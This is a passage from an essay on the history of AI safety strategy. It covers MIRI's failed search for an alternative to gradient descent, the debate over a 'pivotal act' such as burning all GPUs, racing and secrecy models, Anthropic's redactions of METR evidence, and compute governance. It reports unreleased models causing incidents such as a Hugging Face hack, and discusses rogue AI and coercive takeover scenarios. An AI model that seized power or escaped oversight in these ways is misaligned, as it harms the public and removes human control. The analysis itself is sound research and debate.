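Models with downloadable weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run and modify, are not far behind closed models, at least in cybersecurity. The strongest downloadable model in that field in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

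Chinese companies have stayed this close with less hardware at home. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first full model to reason at length before answering, within months and with less training. So money does not buy a long lead, and a clever follower can make up for part of a shortage of chips. But the followers are small only in comparison with the leaders, since 7% of Colossus 2 is still equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

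On this evidence, Hanson was right that improvements spread, whether through papers, employees who change jobs, or the models themselves. The careful builders had hoped for a lead long enough to finish their safety work and then stop everyone else. A lead of a few months would give them little time for either.

These comparisons cover only released models, and a company may have a much better one that it hasn't released. They also describe a period in which every leading company improved at a roughly similar pace. Yudkowsky's takeoff was supposed to last days or weeks. If one company's AI began to improve that fast, a lead of a few months would be more than enough time to complete the takeoff, and the fact that its rivals had always caught up before would be little reason to expect them to do so again.

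## MIRI's second attempt, 2017–2023

By 2013 MIRI planned to build AGI only "as necessary", but its leaders still thought that a careful project had to build AGI before anyone else and use it to protect the world. They also thought that AGI made from ever larger neural networks would be too opaque to align, that is, to give goals that are reliably good for people. In 2017 they began looking for a better approach for a careful project to build on.

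### Reasoning backwards from a good outcome

MIRI (2017) explained the reasoning in an appeal to donors. It started with the outcome it wanted, asked what was most likely to bring that about, and then asked the same about each answer until it reached something people could already work on.

MIRI's goal was the best possible long-run future for all sentient beings. Nobody knows what that future looks like, and MIRI thought that anyone who rushed to impose an answer would probably make catastrophic mistakes. It therefore thought humanity needed a "stable period" to become wiser and learn how to align much more powerful AIs. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI could destroy humanity at short notice.

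MIRI expected this to take a new technology. It also expected AGI to arrive before any other invention that could do the job, so it thought the most likely way to get the technology in time was to have an early AGI develop it. The AGI would carry out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks and would not run the world. MIRI called it a "minimal aligned AGI". It would have only the abilities those tasks required, because each extra ability would be one more thing to align. Yudkowsky had been writing since 2015 about limited AGIs of this kind, which were much less ambitious than the Friendly AI he described in 2001.

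The builder had to be a "strategically adequate" project, a phrase MIRI later changed to "operationally adequate". Such a project guards its secrets, has enough resources, cares about the common good and puts alignment first. It has a "security mindset", so it looks for hidden assumptions that could make a design fail. It also has "trustworthy command", which Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* to mean that everyone in charge must understand the danger, and that non-technical managers must not interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code.

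The project also needs a long enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety, and its developers have to know which problem each part of their system is solving. MIRI didn't think most approaches to AGI would allow that understanding, and expected that aligning such systems after they were built would take years. Researchers therefore had to steer the field early towards designs people could understand, which was the step MIRI was working on.

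Some readers mistook these steps for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. Bensinger clarified that they were what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI itself was "not trying to develop AGI". It hoped to pass its insights to whoever built AGI, whether that was a small start-up, a multinational collaboration, or something in between.

MIRI had concluded that a careful builder was needed, but it did not think any existing project met all the conditions, and it had no power to make DeepMind or OpenAI meet them. The required lead was also a problem, because the leading companies later turned out to be only months ahead of one another.

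### An alternative to gradient descent

Companies train neural networks by gradient descent. A program measures the network's errors on some examples and works out, for each of the network's adjustable numbers, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the errors. It then changes each number slightly in that direction and repeats the process many times. The finished network may work very well even if no one knows how it works.

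In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, compared this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. Soares feared that gradient descent could similarly produce an AGI whose goals differed from the ones its developers had trained it for.

MIRI wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", meaning a new way to produce capable systems that would be as widely useful as gradient descent but understandable from the start. The method did not have to be as fast or efficient as gradient descent, and Soares did not expect it to recognise pictures of cats soon. He gave few technical details because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties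 to mathematical logic.

Soares called the immediate goal "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By twenty he no longer was, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn. He thought that even "optimization" was still a confused idea, and that nobody could safely aim a powerful AI at a goal without a clearer understanding of it.

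MIRI, which had earlier been able to use only a rare kind of mathematician, now wanted engineers as good as Google's better programmers. They didn't need a doctorate or machine learning experience. In 2017 MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers in two years, most of them software engineers, and by the end of 2019 it had added eight. Its spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because it moved staff during the pandemic. MIRI now had about as much money as its staff had once wanted for building Friendly AI, and was spending it on an earlier stage of the problem.

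MIRI's second attempt still relied on part of the small-team scenario. Soares believed that small communities often clear up deep confusions, citing the physicists Faraday and Maxwell as examples. But even if MIRI had found its new method, somebody would have had to use it, and a company racing its rivals has little reason to choose a slower method unless it is well ahead or unusually worried.

### "Largely failed"

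In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die soon. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that progress had been limited and that senior staff had become more pessimistic. Soares said the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought the research was moving too slowly, given how soon they expected AGI. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about most of the approaches other groups were trying.

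MIRI never published most of the results, so outsiders have little evidence besides this verdict. It is probably reliable, because Soares and Yudkowsky knew the work well, had wanted it to succeed, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure to their donors. So we have fairly good evidence that a small, well-funded group with no customers and little pressure to publish failed to find a practical alternative to gradient descent in about three years.

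We know much less about why the attempt failed. Soares did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Another team might succeed with the same ideas if MIRI did the work badly, but would be wasting its time if the theory was wrong. Without the results, nobody outside MIRI can tell which explanation is more likely or learn from the mistakes.

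It is also hard to tell how much MIRI achieved along the way. Soares admitted that the evidence for "deconfusion" was mostly abstract argument, with little support from working demonstrations. He also said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, the difficulty about self-trust that Yudkowsky had described to Baez. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but readers can't check the solution from that announcement. MIRI published some theoretical work in these years, but warned that it was unrepresentative of the rest.

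A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), said that MIRI kept research private for fear of speeding up AI, but that this fear was not why it lacked complete lists of results and spending. MIRI wanted donors who would let it try strange things without justifying each one. This gave the researchers freedom but left donors unable to judge the work, a problem Karnofsky had complained about in 2011.

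The failure counts against the hope that a few talented people could quickly work out the theory that safe AGI would need. It doesn't show that a small team can't build AGI, since MIRI wasn't trying to.

### The pivotal act

MIRI's 2017 appeal was vague about how an AGI would end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky called this step a "pivotal act", a single large action, taken with a first aligned AGI, that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. He had long expected a Friendly AI to stop its rivals, but this was now the first AGI's main purpose, and its other uses could come later.

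By 2021 Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to manage even this. In an online chat that September, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he called the situation "incredibly grim". He imagined that DeepMind would build the first AGI and that somebody else would have one about a year later, if nobody stole the code sooner. About a year after that, the technology would start to reach Facebook, intelligence agencies and hobbyists, and one of them would run it at full power and kill everyone. A participant asked why a few cooperating companies couldn't use an aligned AGI to prevent this. Yudkowsky answered that an AGI powerful enough to stop the next group would be too hard to align in the three months to two years before that group caught up.

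He still wanted a small team, as he had ten years earlier when he talked of nine people in a basement. He had a few ideas to try in machine learning, but he needed trustworthy people whose work would stay private. He suggested that five particular people at Anthropic, separated from the rest of the company, might be a start.

In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argued that building a weaker AGI would not solve the problem, because an AGI weak enough to be safe without much effort would also be too weak to stop other people from building a dangerous one. His example of a strong enough act was burning all the world's GPUs (graphics processors). Using a language model to improve public debate, he argued, would not stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later.

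This makes the 2017 plan look much harder. If Yudkowsky was right, even a "minimal" AGI, just capable enough to end the acute risk period, would also be capable enough to cause a catastrophe if its builders made a mistake.

### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, thought even planning a pivotal act would make a group more dangerous. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he imagines a team that means to shut down every other AGI project by force, perhaps with hacking, tiny robots or threats. It has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, so other institutions won't want to work with it. As it grows, its members know one another less well and start to worry about traitors. Once they have a powerful AI, they feel pressure to use it before their rivals can defend themselves. If the rivals hear about the plan from former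 employees, they have a reason to hurry too.

Critch agreed that if the world let every AGI project continue, one of them would probably cause human extinction. But he denied that the first careful company had to stop the others by itself. He thought companies would probably develop other surprising abilities before AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who might then support regulation. He even wanted humanity to have ways of disabling computers running an out-of-control AI, but he didn't want AGI companies to be the ones planning to build such weapons.

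One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People considered pivotal acts because they saw no way to make the United Nations care. Another doubted that anyone had to shut down the other projects, since a safe AI could help people defend themselves, for example by supplying vaccines against new viruses. This commenter later conceded that less cautious projects might overtake the safe one.

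Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many institutions share the work. For example, several states and companies might make the Internet far more secure and install devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any machine that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such things are. He thought Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vaguer. A commenter who worked on hardware and software systems worried about false alarms, especially if the suspect computers were in China or Russia.

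Bensinger objected that a careful group would already be slower than its rivals, and that each extra step or partner would leave it less time for alignment. He preferred to look for less destructive acts, such as using an AGI to help make thousands of fast-running computer copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch the world's AGI projects and step in only where necessary. He also thought people should discuss such acts openly for years, because a group that improvised one at the last minute would be more likely to cause a disaster.

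Bensinger was right that the subject should not be taboo, but Critch had the better argument about his main worry, AGI companies that intend to carry out a pivotal act. A company that believes a rival will destroy its computers has good reason to race, and Hanson had warned in 2008 that most people would see such a project as an act of war. Yudkowsky was right that Critch had not shown how to avoid coercion. The pivotal act required someone to align a very powerful AGI on the first attempt, while Critch's process required governments and companies to agree in time.

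### Policy before research

In 2023 MIRI decided to try persuading governments. Its leaders had grown even less hopeful about technical research, and GPT-4 was better than some of them had expected. They were also pleasantly surprised by how seriously people outside the field took the danger. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* that March was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. Critch had said that surprising new abilities might win over outsiders, and ChatGPT seems to have had some of that effect.

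MIRI prioritised policy and communication over research, and began to work for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought this was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. One dissenter at MIRI argued that research was still what the organisation did best, and that technical evidence would persuade regulators and AI companies better than philosophical arguments.

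Yudkowsky and Soares now thought that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted a halt so that humanity could first make people smarter, perhaps by copying human brains into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people, not so that people like themselves could finish the old research. In 2004, Dai had recommended preparing for this approach, and a long enough halt would remove Yudkowsky's old objection that AI would come first.

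## Secrecy, from the private team to unreleased models

If one idea and an ordinary computer are enough to build AGI, a team that publishes the idea lets anyone build it, including people who would be careless. In 2000, when Yudkowsky thought a superhuman AI would be good for humanity, he planned to give away his source code. By 2011 he thought one built carelessly would kill everyone, and he wanted to keep the knowledge within a group small enough that no one in it would defect.

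The argument depends as much on cheap hardware as on a decisive idea. If a method requires billions of dollars' worth of computers, only people who have those computers can do harm with it.

### Nondisclosed by default

In 2018, MIRI adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

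Soares was worried partly because he couldn't predict what an insight into alignment would lead to. It might be like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This lets people see how large their errors can be but doesn't speed up ordinary calculations, and MIRI would want to spread a result like that as widely as possible. Or it might be like probability theory, which can't sort photographs of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of methods that can. It might take MIRI many years to find out which kind of insight it had, so Soares favoured long delays. He admitted that this worry mattered less if AGI was close, because other researchers would have little time to turn MIRI's ideas into more capable systems.

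Soares's other reasons were mostly about productivity. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Secrecy also meant they spent less time explaining half-formed thoughts. Soares compared these thoughts to Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore until Maxwell had turned them into equations.

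These are good reasons for delay, and they would hold even if nothing MIRI found was dangerous. Soares did not say that any particular result was dangerous. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member he quoted, recalled that the group had checked "paranoidly" whether it was safe to publish logical induction, even though this method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet involved no practical engineering.

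Soares expected the policy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to attract and judge recruits, get scientific feedback from outsiders, and show donors that its work deserved support. He hoped to make up for some of the lost recruitment, but thought MIRI would probably have to accept the problems with feedback and funding in full.

Donations held up fairly well. The fundraiser that opened four days after the announcement raised $946,981 from 345 donors, according to MIRI (2018), well past its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. The loss of feedback probably did more harm, because few people outside MIRI were able to spot mistakes early in the research, which eventually failed.

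### Two teams in a race

A team can hide its progress as well as its ideas. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford asked what happens when teams know how far along their rivals are.

In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

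In an example with two teams, *e* = 1, so each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and µ = 2, so capability can make twice as much difference to the score as safety.

Suppose first that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that both are completely safe. Each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises that chance by half a percentage point. But it also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Neither team has a reason to reduce its safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

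Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's. If the rival sets its safety at half its capability, a team that chooses safety *s* wins with probability *x* − *s*. Its expected payoff is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is also half of *x*. A team with the maximum capability of 2 takes every precaution, while a team with a capability of 1 takes only half of them, because its rival may be more capable. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

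If both teams know everything, the weaker team will drop as many precautions as it must to have a chance, because it gets nothing if it loses. The leader therefore has to limit its safety level to the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. It can be completely safe only with a lead of 1 or more. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

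The same formulas give these risks for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest, but full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge when skill matters little and the teams don't much mind losing to each other. Going from two teams to five can increase the danger more than any amount of information. This counts against the build-it-first plan, because each worried group that follows it adds another team.

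The model is a weak argument for secrecy today. In its safest case, teams don't know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. It's much less true of companies that forecast their models' performance with scaling laws and compare scores on public tests. The model also assumes that the first AI settles the outcome, and it leaves out copying, so it can't be used to judge whether publishing a method is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

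### What openness does to a lead

Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if everyone can copy the same algorithms, developers will differ mainly in their computers and data, and more of them will be close to the front. The leader then has little time to stop for safety work. If making a finished AI safe takes another six months, a developer with a smaller lead has to skip the work or let someone else go first. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. This is a serious objection to openness, since the leading companies have been only a few months apart.

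OpenAI's founders had hoped that openness would keep AI out of the hands of a single group. Bostrom thought openness probably would make a monopoly less likely, except in a case that matches the small-team scenario, where hardware is plentiful and only one last insight is missing. Openness then gives every small group everything else it needs, so one of them is more likely to find the insight and gain a monopoly. If hardware is scarce, sharing the algorithms leaves power with whoever already owns the computers. Bostrom said in 2017 that nobody knew whether hardware or insight would be the bottleneck. Since then it has mostly been hardware, so a lone programmer who reads about a better training method today can't use it to train a frontier model. This makes the original reason for secrecy much weaker.

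The risk from small groups hasn't disappeared. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls severalfold every year, so a small group may soon be able to use a method that only a few companies can use now. The leaders will probably have something better by then, but a small group could still do harm with a weaker model.

Bostrom also gave a good argument for openness, which is that outsiders are especially useful for checking whether an AI is safe. Developers can fool themselves more easily about its safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about its abilities. He wanted developers to share their safety techniques and goals, but was much warier of sharing code and scientific results once advanced AI was near. He noted that a project could start open and close later, but its early openness would then not be a credible promise to share the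 benefits.

OpenAI did start out open and become more secretive later, as Sutskever had privately proposed in 2016. In February 2019 it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, but released it that November. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it published a long technical report that left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. Those details would mainly have helped a few rich rivals, whereas with GPT-2 OpenAI had worried about misuse by anyone with a decent computer.

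### Redacted evidence

What Anthropic hid in November 2026 shows the same change. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had spent months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access as "unprecedented". That access covered training compute, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

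METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

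Helping less careful rivals go faster could be dangerous. But a company that cared only about profit would make the same redactions, and a reader can't tell how much each motive counted. Publishing the conclusion while redacting the details is also risky under the racing model, in which knowing about a rival's progress makes teams cut corners. Anthropic's rivals now know roughly how fast it is moving, but outside scientists can't check the finding. Keeping the conclusion secret too would have been worse, since everyone else needs to know how little time they may have.

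Outside reviewers do catch problems in companies' risk reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that Anthropic had miscounted a missing answer in a staff survey and that the survey was little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic's August report had a public and a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic told the public its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's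 early warning threshold.

Companies don't always hide this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. Apart from some exceptions that METR marked, they redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Anthropic also had the right to veto a review of another part of its August report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it redacted nothing. However, they had worked only from the company's own report, and a company has reason to redact more when an evaluator learns more about how it trains its models.

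Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued against this kind of secrecy six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions, but wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors find it legally and socially hard to share detailed information in private, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public reports. Outside scientists would also have different incentives, because a catastrophe would hurt them as much as anyone but they gain much less from faster AI development. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it did a good job or was just friendly to the company.

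Cotra's argument is stronger where the evidence is about safety. The right course is less clear when the same numbers show both how dangerous a company's research is and how to copy it.

### Models that stay inside

A finished model is the nearest thing today to the single dangerous idea. It costs a fortune to train but almost nothing to copy, so a thief could get it without paying for the training. A company that releases a model also can't be sure that nobody will get past its safeguards and use it to attack computer systems. These are strong reasons to guard a model, and sometimes to withhold it. But a thief would still need a lot of hardware to get the most out of it. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times the computing power the public has.

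Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the more powerful models can be released safely. More than two dozen people described the internal debates to her. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others want to stop training new ones.

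Keeping a model inside the company that built it does not contain it. An Anthropic spokesperson made this point to Mills, and unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Withholding a model prevents outsiders from misusing it, but does not protect the public from the model itself or from the company.

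Secrecy also concentrates power. Mills describes a proposal for the top companies to keep the strongest AI in-house and offer outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. That would make them more like UberTool, Hanson's imaginary firm that kept its best tools to itself and used them to build better ones. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought people were right to fear such concentration when OpenAI was new, and the companies had far less to withhold then.

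The cost of computing limits how much a company can keep secret. MIRI could keep a few researchers' work private for years on donations, but a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computers needs customers, or investors who expect customers. It may therefore have to keep releasing models, though not necessarily its best one.

Mowshowitz says Congress should see the unredacted METR report, by subpoena if necessary. This confidential review would keep the training methods from rivals and still let an outsider disagree with the company. Everyone else would have to trust the reviewers' account of what they had seen.

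## Governments and institutions in a plan that left them out

Congress could subpoena METR's full report because it knows who wrote the report and which company it covers. In the small-team scenario there is no such company. Lawmakers could ban the work, but inspectors would have nothing to look for, because a few people would be writing the program on ordinary computers in an office that looks like any other from the outside.

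### Why a ban would stop only the careful

Suppose a hundred groups could build a dangerous AGI, and inspectors have a 95% chance of finding and stopping each one. If these chances are independent, the inspectors have about a 0.6% chance of stopping all hundred (0.95^100). With only five groups, they would have about a 77% chance of stopping them all. The small-team scenario is worse than the first case, because many groups could do the work and each would be hard to find. A ban might also do harm, since careful people are the most likely to obey it.

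This argument depends on the claim that the first system settles the outcome. If one hidden AGI could do only limited damage, a ban that stopped 95 out of 100 groups would be very successful by the standards of most laws.

People more often assumed the argument than wrote it down. One of the plainest statements of it is in a comment on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a LessWrong post by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the long-term future. The commenter said surveillance would have to catch every secret attempt by a powerful government to develop something that might need "nothing beyond a few programmers in a few rooms running code". Tomasik agreed that compliance would be much harder to check than it is for nuclear weapons.

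In the same discussion, the economist James Miller quoted imaginary presidential orders from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, China's entire AI programme consists of twenty software engineers, so the CIA has little hope of infiltrating it. The president considers letting each country monitor the other's programme, but realises that both would show the visitors a fake one and carry on in secret, so he tells his own team to hurry. A project that outsiders can find is easier to include in a treaty, but also easier to bomb. In another order, the Chinese project is big enough for American spies to locate, and the president calls for an air strike.

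### Moving to Australia

In 2000, Yudkowsky saw governments mainly as an obstacle. In his first plan, he told supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if they passed. He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He expected milder measures, such as an end to government funding or a duty to disclose research, but thought some laws might be inconvenient enough to force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He therefore wanted the project to keep copies of its work in several countries. He saw a slight chance that legislators would drop a ban if they knew it would only send the industry abroad. If they went ahead, the project could go underground, with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code.

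He also described the easiest path to the Singularity, which needed rich supporters in Silicon Valley, supercomputer companies that believed in the project or chose to ignore it, no interference from politicians, and technophobes who were worrying about something else. He doubted that all this would happen, because somebody was bound to spread the idea more widely. For the same reason, he called the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory "somewhat moot". But people could hear about the project without having a say in it, and he did not propose to give them one.

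These passages are weak evidence about the institute's later attitude. Yudkowsky wrote them when he expected superhuman AI to be good for people, so he saw regulation as a threat to something valuable. He was also planning an open-source project, which needed somewhere to relocate because it would have been easier to find than a private team that kept quiet.

By 2010 the institute feared careless AI projects and had a different reason for not relying on the law. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, had suggested that the world restrict such technologies. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) replied that AI's benefits, and the advantage it would give whoever had it, would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce". They gave this as a reason for concentrating on Friendly AI.

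They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and thought there might be a glut of hardware by the time somebody solved it. If so, inspectors would have learned little from watching the hardware. They did not say, however, that inspectors would be unable to find a small team. Their case against a treaty is one sentence long, which is very little for the main alternative to building a Friendly AI. Countries have signed many treaties even though a cheat could profit from breaking them.

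### The people who did study governments

The same paper also asked for research on international cooperation and on how to avoid an AI arms race. It cited a 2009 conference paper on arms control by Carl Shulman, one of its authors. According to Tomasik's post, Shulman suggested lie detection as one way for governments to become more transparent to one another. Lie detection was a sensible response to the small-team scenario, because inspectors could question people even if they couldn't find the computers. The institute paid Shulman's salary for years, and he worked mostly on strategy, so it did not ignore the subject.

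Tomasik thought governments had a decent chance of building AGI first, because powerful militaries would not leave such a dangerous technology in private hands. He thought a private project might escape them by taking off before anyone realised what was coming, staying underground, or moving to a country that would protect it. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had considered the last two.

To prevent a race between states, Tomasik wanted stronger international institutions, better verification methods, and more research on how arms races start and end. One commenter thought two governments would be safer than a "Wild West" of private groups, because two parties are more likely to make a treaty and keep it. But Tomasik guessed that MIRI's kind of research did more good per dollar. He also worried that governments might start racing sooner if they heard about the idea, and asked two people privately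 before posting.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expected states to want control of any project that seemed close to success, and considered how several countries might run one together. He also proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, published a research agenda that divided AI governance into the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and ideal governance.

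The subject was never completely neglected, but for a long time only a few people studied it. Nobody at the institute planned how to get a treaty in nearly as much detail as Yudkowsky planned how to build an AI.

### Other reasons for the gap

The institute was also very small. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser says he moved from strategy research to technical research partly because nobody else would start making technical progress. A few people with no political connections may reasonably prefer mathematics to lobbying. But hardly anyone was working on AI treaties either, so Muehlhauser's reason could have led them to work on treaties instead.

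Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, thought leaving governments out was mostly a mistake. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she makes fun of people who spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike machine and then dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She begins with ten reasons she had heard for not trying, none of which is that inspectors could not find a small team. Some people feared losing a race to China or offending friends who were AI researchers. Others thought that coordinating the whole world was too hard, that regulators were ignorant, or that a delay would only postpone death by a few years.

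She also suspected less respectable motives. Some people hoped AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, some hated to look like Luddites, and some found the research too interesting to give up. The subject also seemed close to taboo.

Grace's list is good evidence that other causes were enough to keep the gap open in 2022. It is weaker evidence about 2005, because by 2022 everyone could see that the leading models needed enormous machines. She also describes people treating a regulation as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project, a habit that may be left over from the older scenario. That standard is correct if any small group can destroy the world from an office, but it is a poor way to judge most other laws.

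She also argued that countries have slowed many valuable technologies, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning, without a world government. These examples are encouraging, but no country could expect to gain control over all the others by developing one of these technologies first.

Her answer to this was a simple game. Two players each own ten units. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that both players lose everything. Her payoffs give these expected gains for the first player:

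| | The other player builds | The other player does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

If *p* is below 45%, building is better whatever the other player does, and the result is an ordinary arms race. If it is above 90%, building is never worth it. Between those values, each player should do what the other does. Grace uses *p* = 50%, where building alone loses one unit on average, but refusing to build while the other player builds loses ten.

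The numbers are made up, as Grace says, and the harm from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building. But an agreement would help most in the middle range, because two frightened players can both stop if each can see that the other has stopped. In the small-team scenario, neither can see whether the other has stopped. The game also shows why the build-it-first plan appealed to people who trusted themselves. A team that thinks its own AGI has only a 10% chance of ending in disaster will build it whatever anyone else does.

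### What the chips changed

Once AGI seemed to need huge amounts of computing power, the inspectors' job looked easier, because fewer groups could build AGI and each group was easier to find.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the case for using this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set, and researchers can change jobs, so governments find all three hard to control. Chips have four properties that make them easier:

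- They are detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.
- They are excludable. A government can keep a physical chip away from someone, whereas an idea is very hard to take back.
- They are quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and work out how much computing they can do.
- Their supply chain is concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips themselves.

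Governments could use these properties to see who is training large models, decide who gets chips, and enforce rules. For example, they could keep a register of advanced chips or require cloud companies to report very large customers. Sastry and colleagues warned that clumsy controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and wanted to leave small-scale computing alone.

In 2012, Muehlhauser said that nuclear weapons need rare materials while AI research needs only "a few computers". By 2024, the comparison with nuclear weapons was much more favourable to inspectors. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Baker reviewed nuclear non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans for lessons on designing an AI treaty. Verification matters because, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025),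 governments may be unable to agree at all unless they can check that the others comply.

Counting chips gets less useful as training becomes more efficient. After a few years, a fixed limit on computing power would allow much more capable models than intended. If the limit keeps falling to compensate, inspectors eventually have to look for small groups again.

### MIRI's treaty

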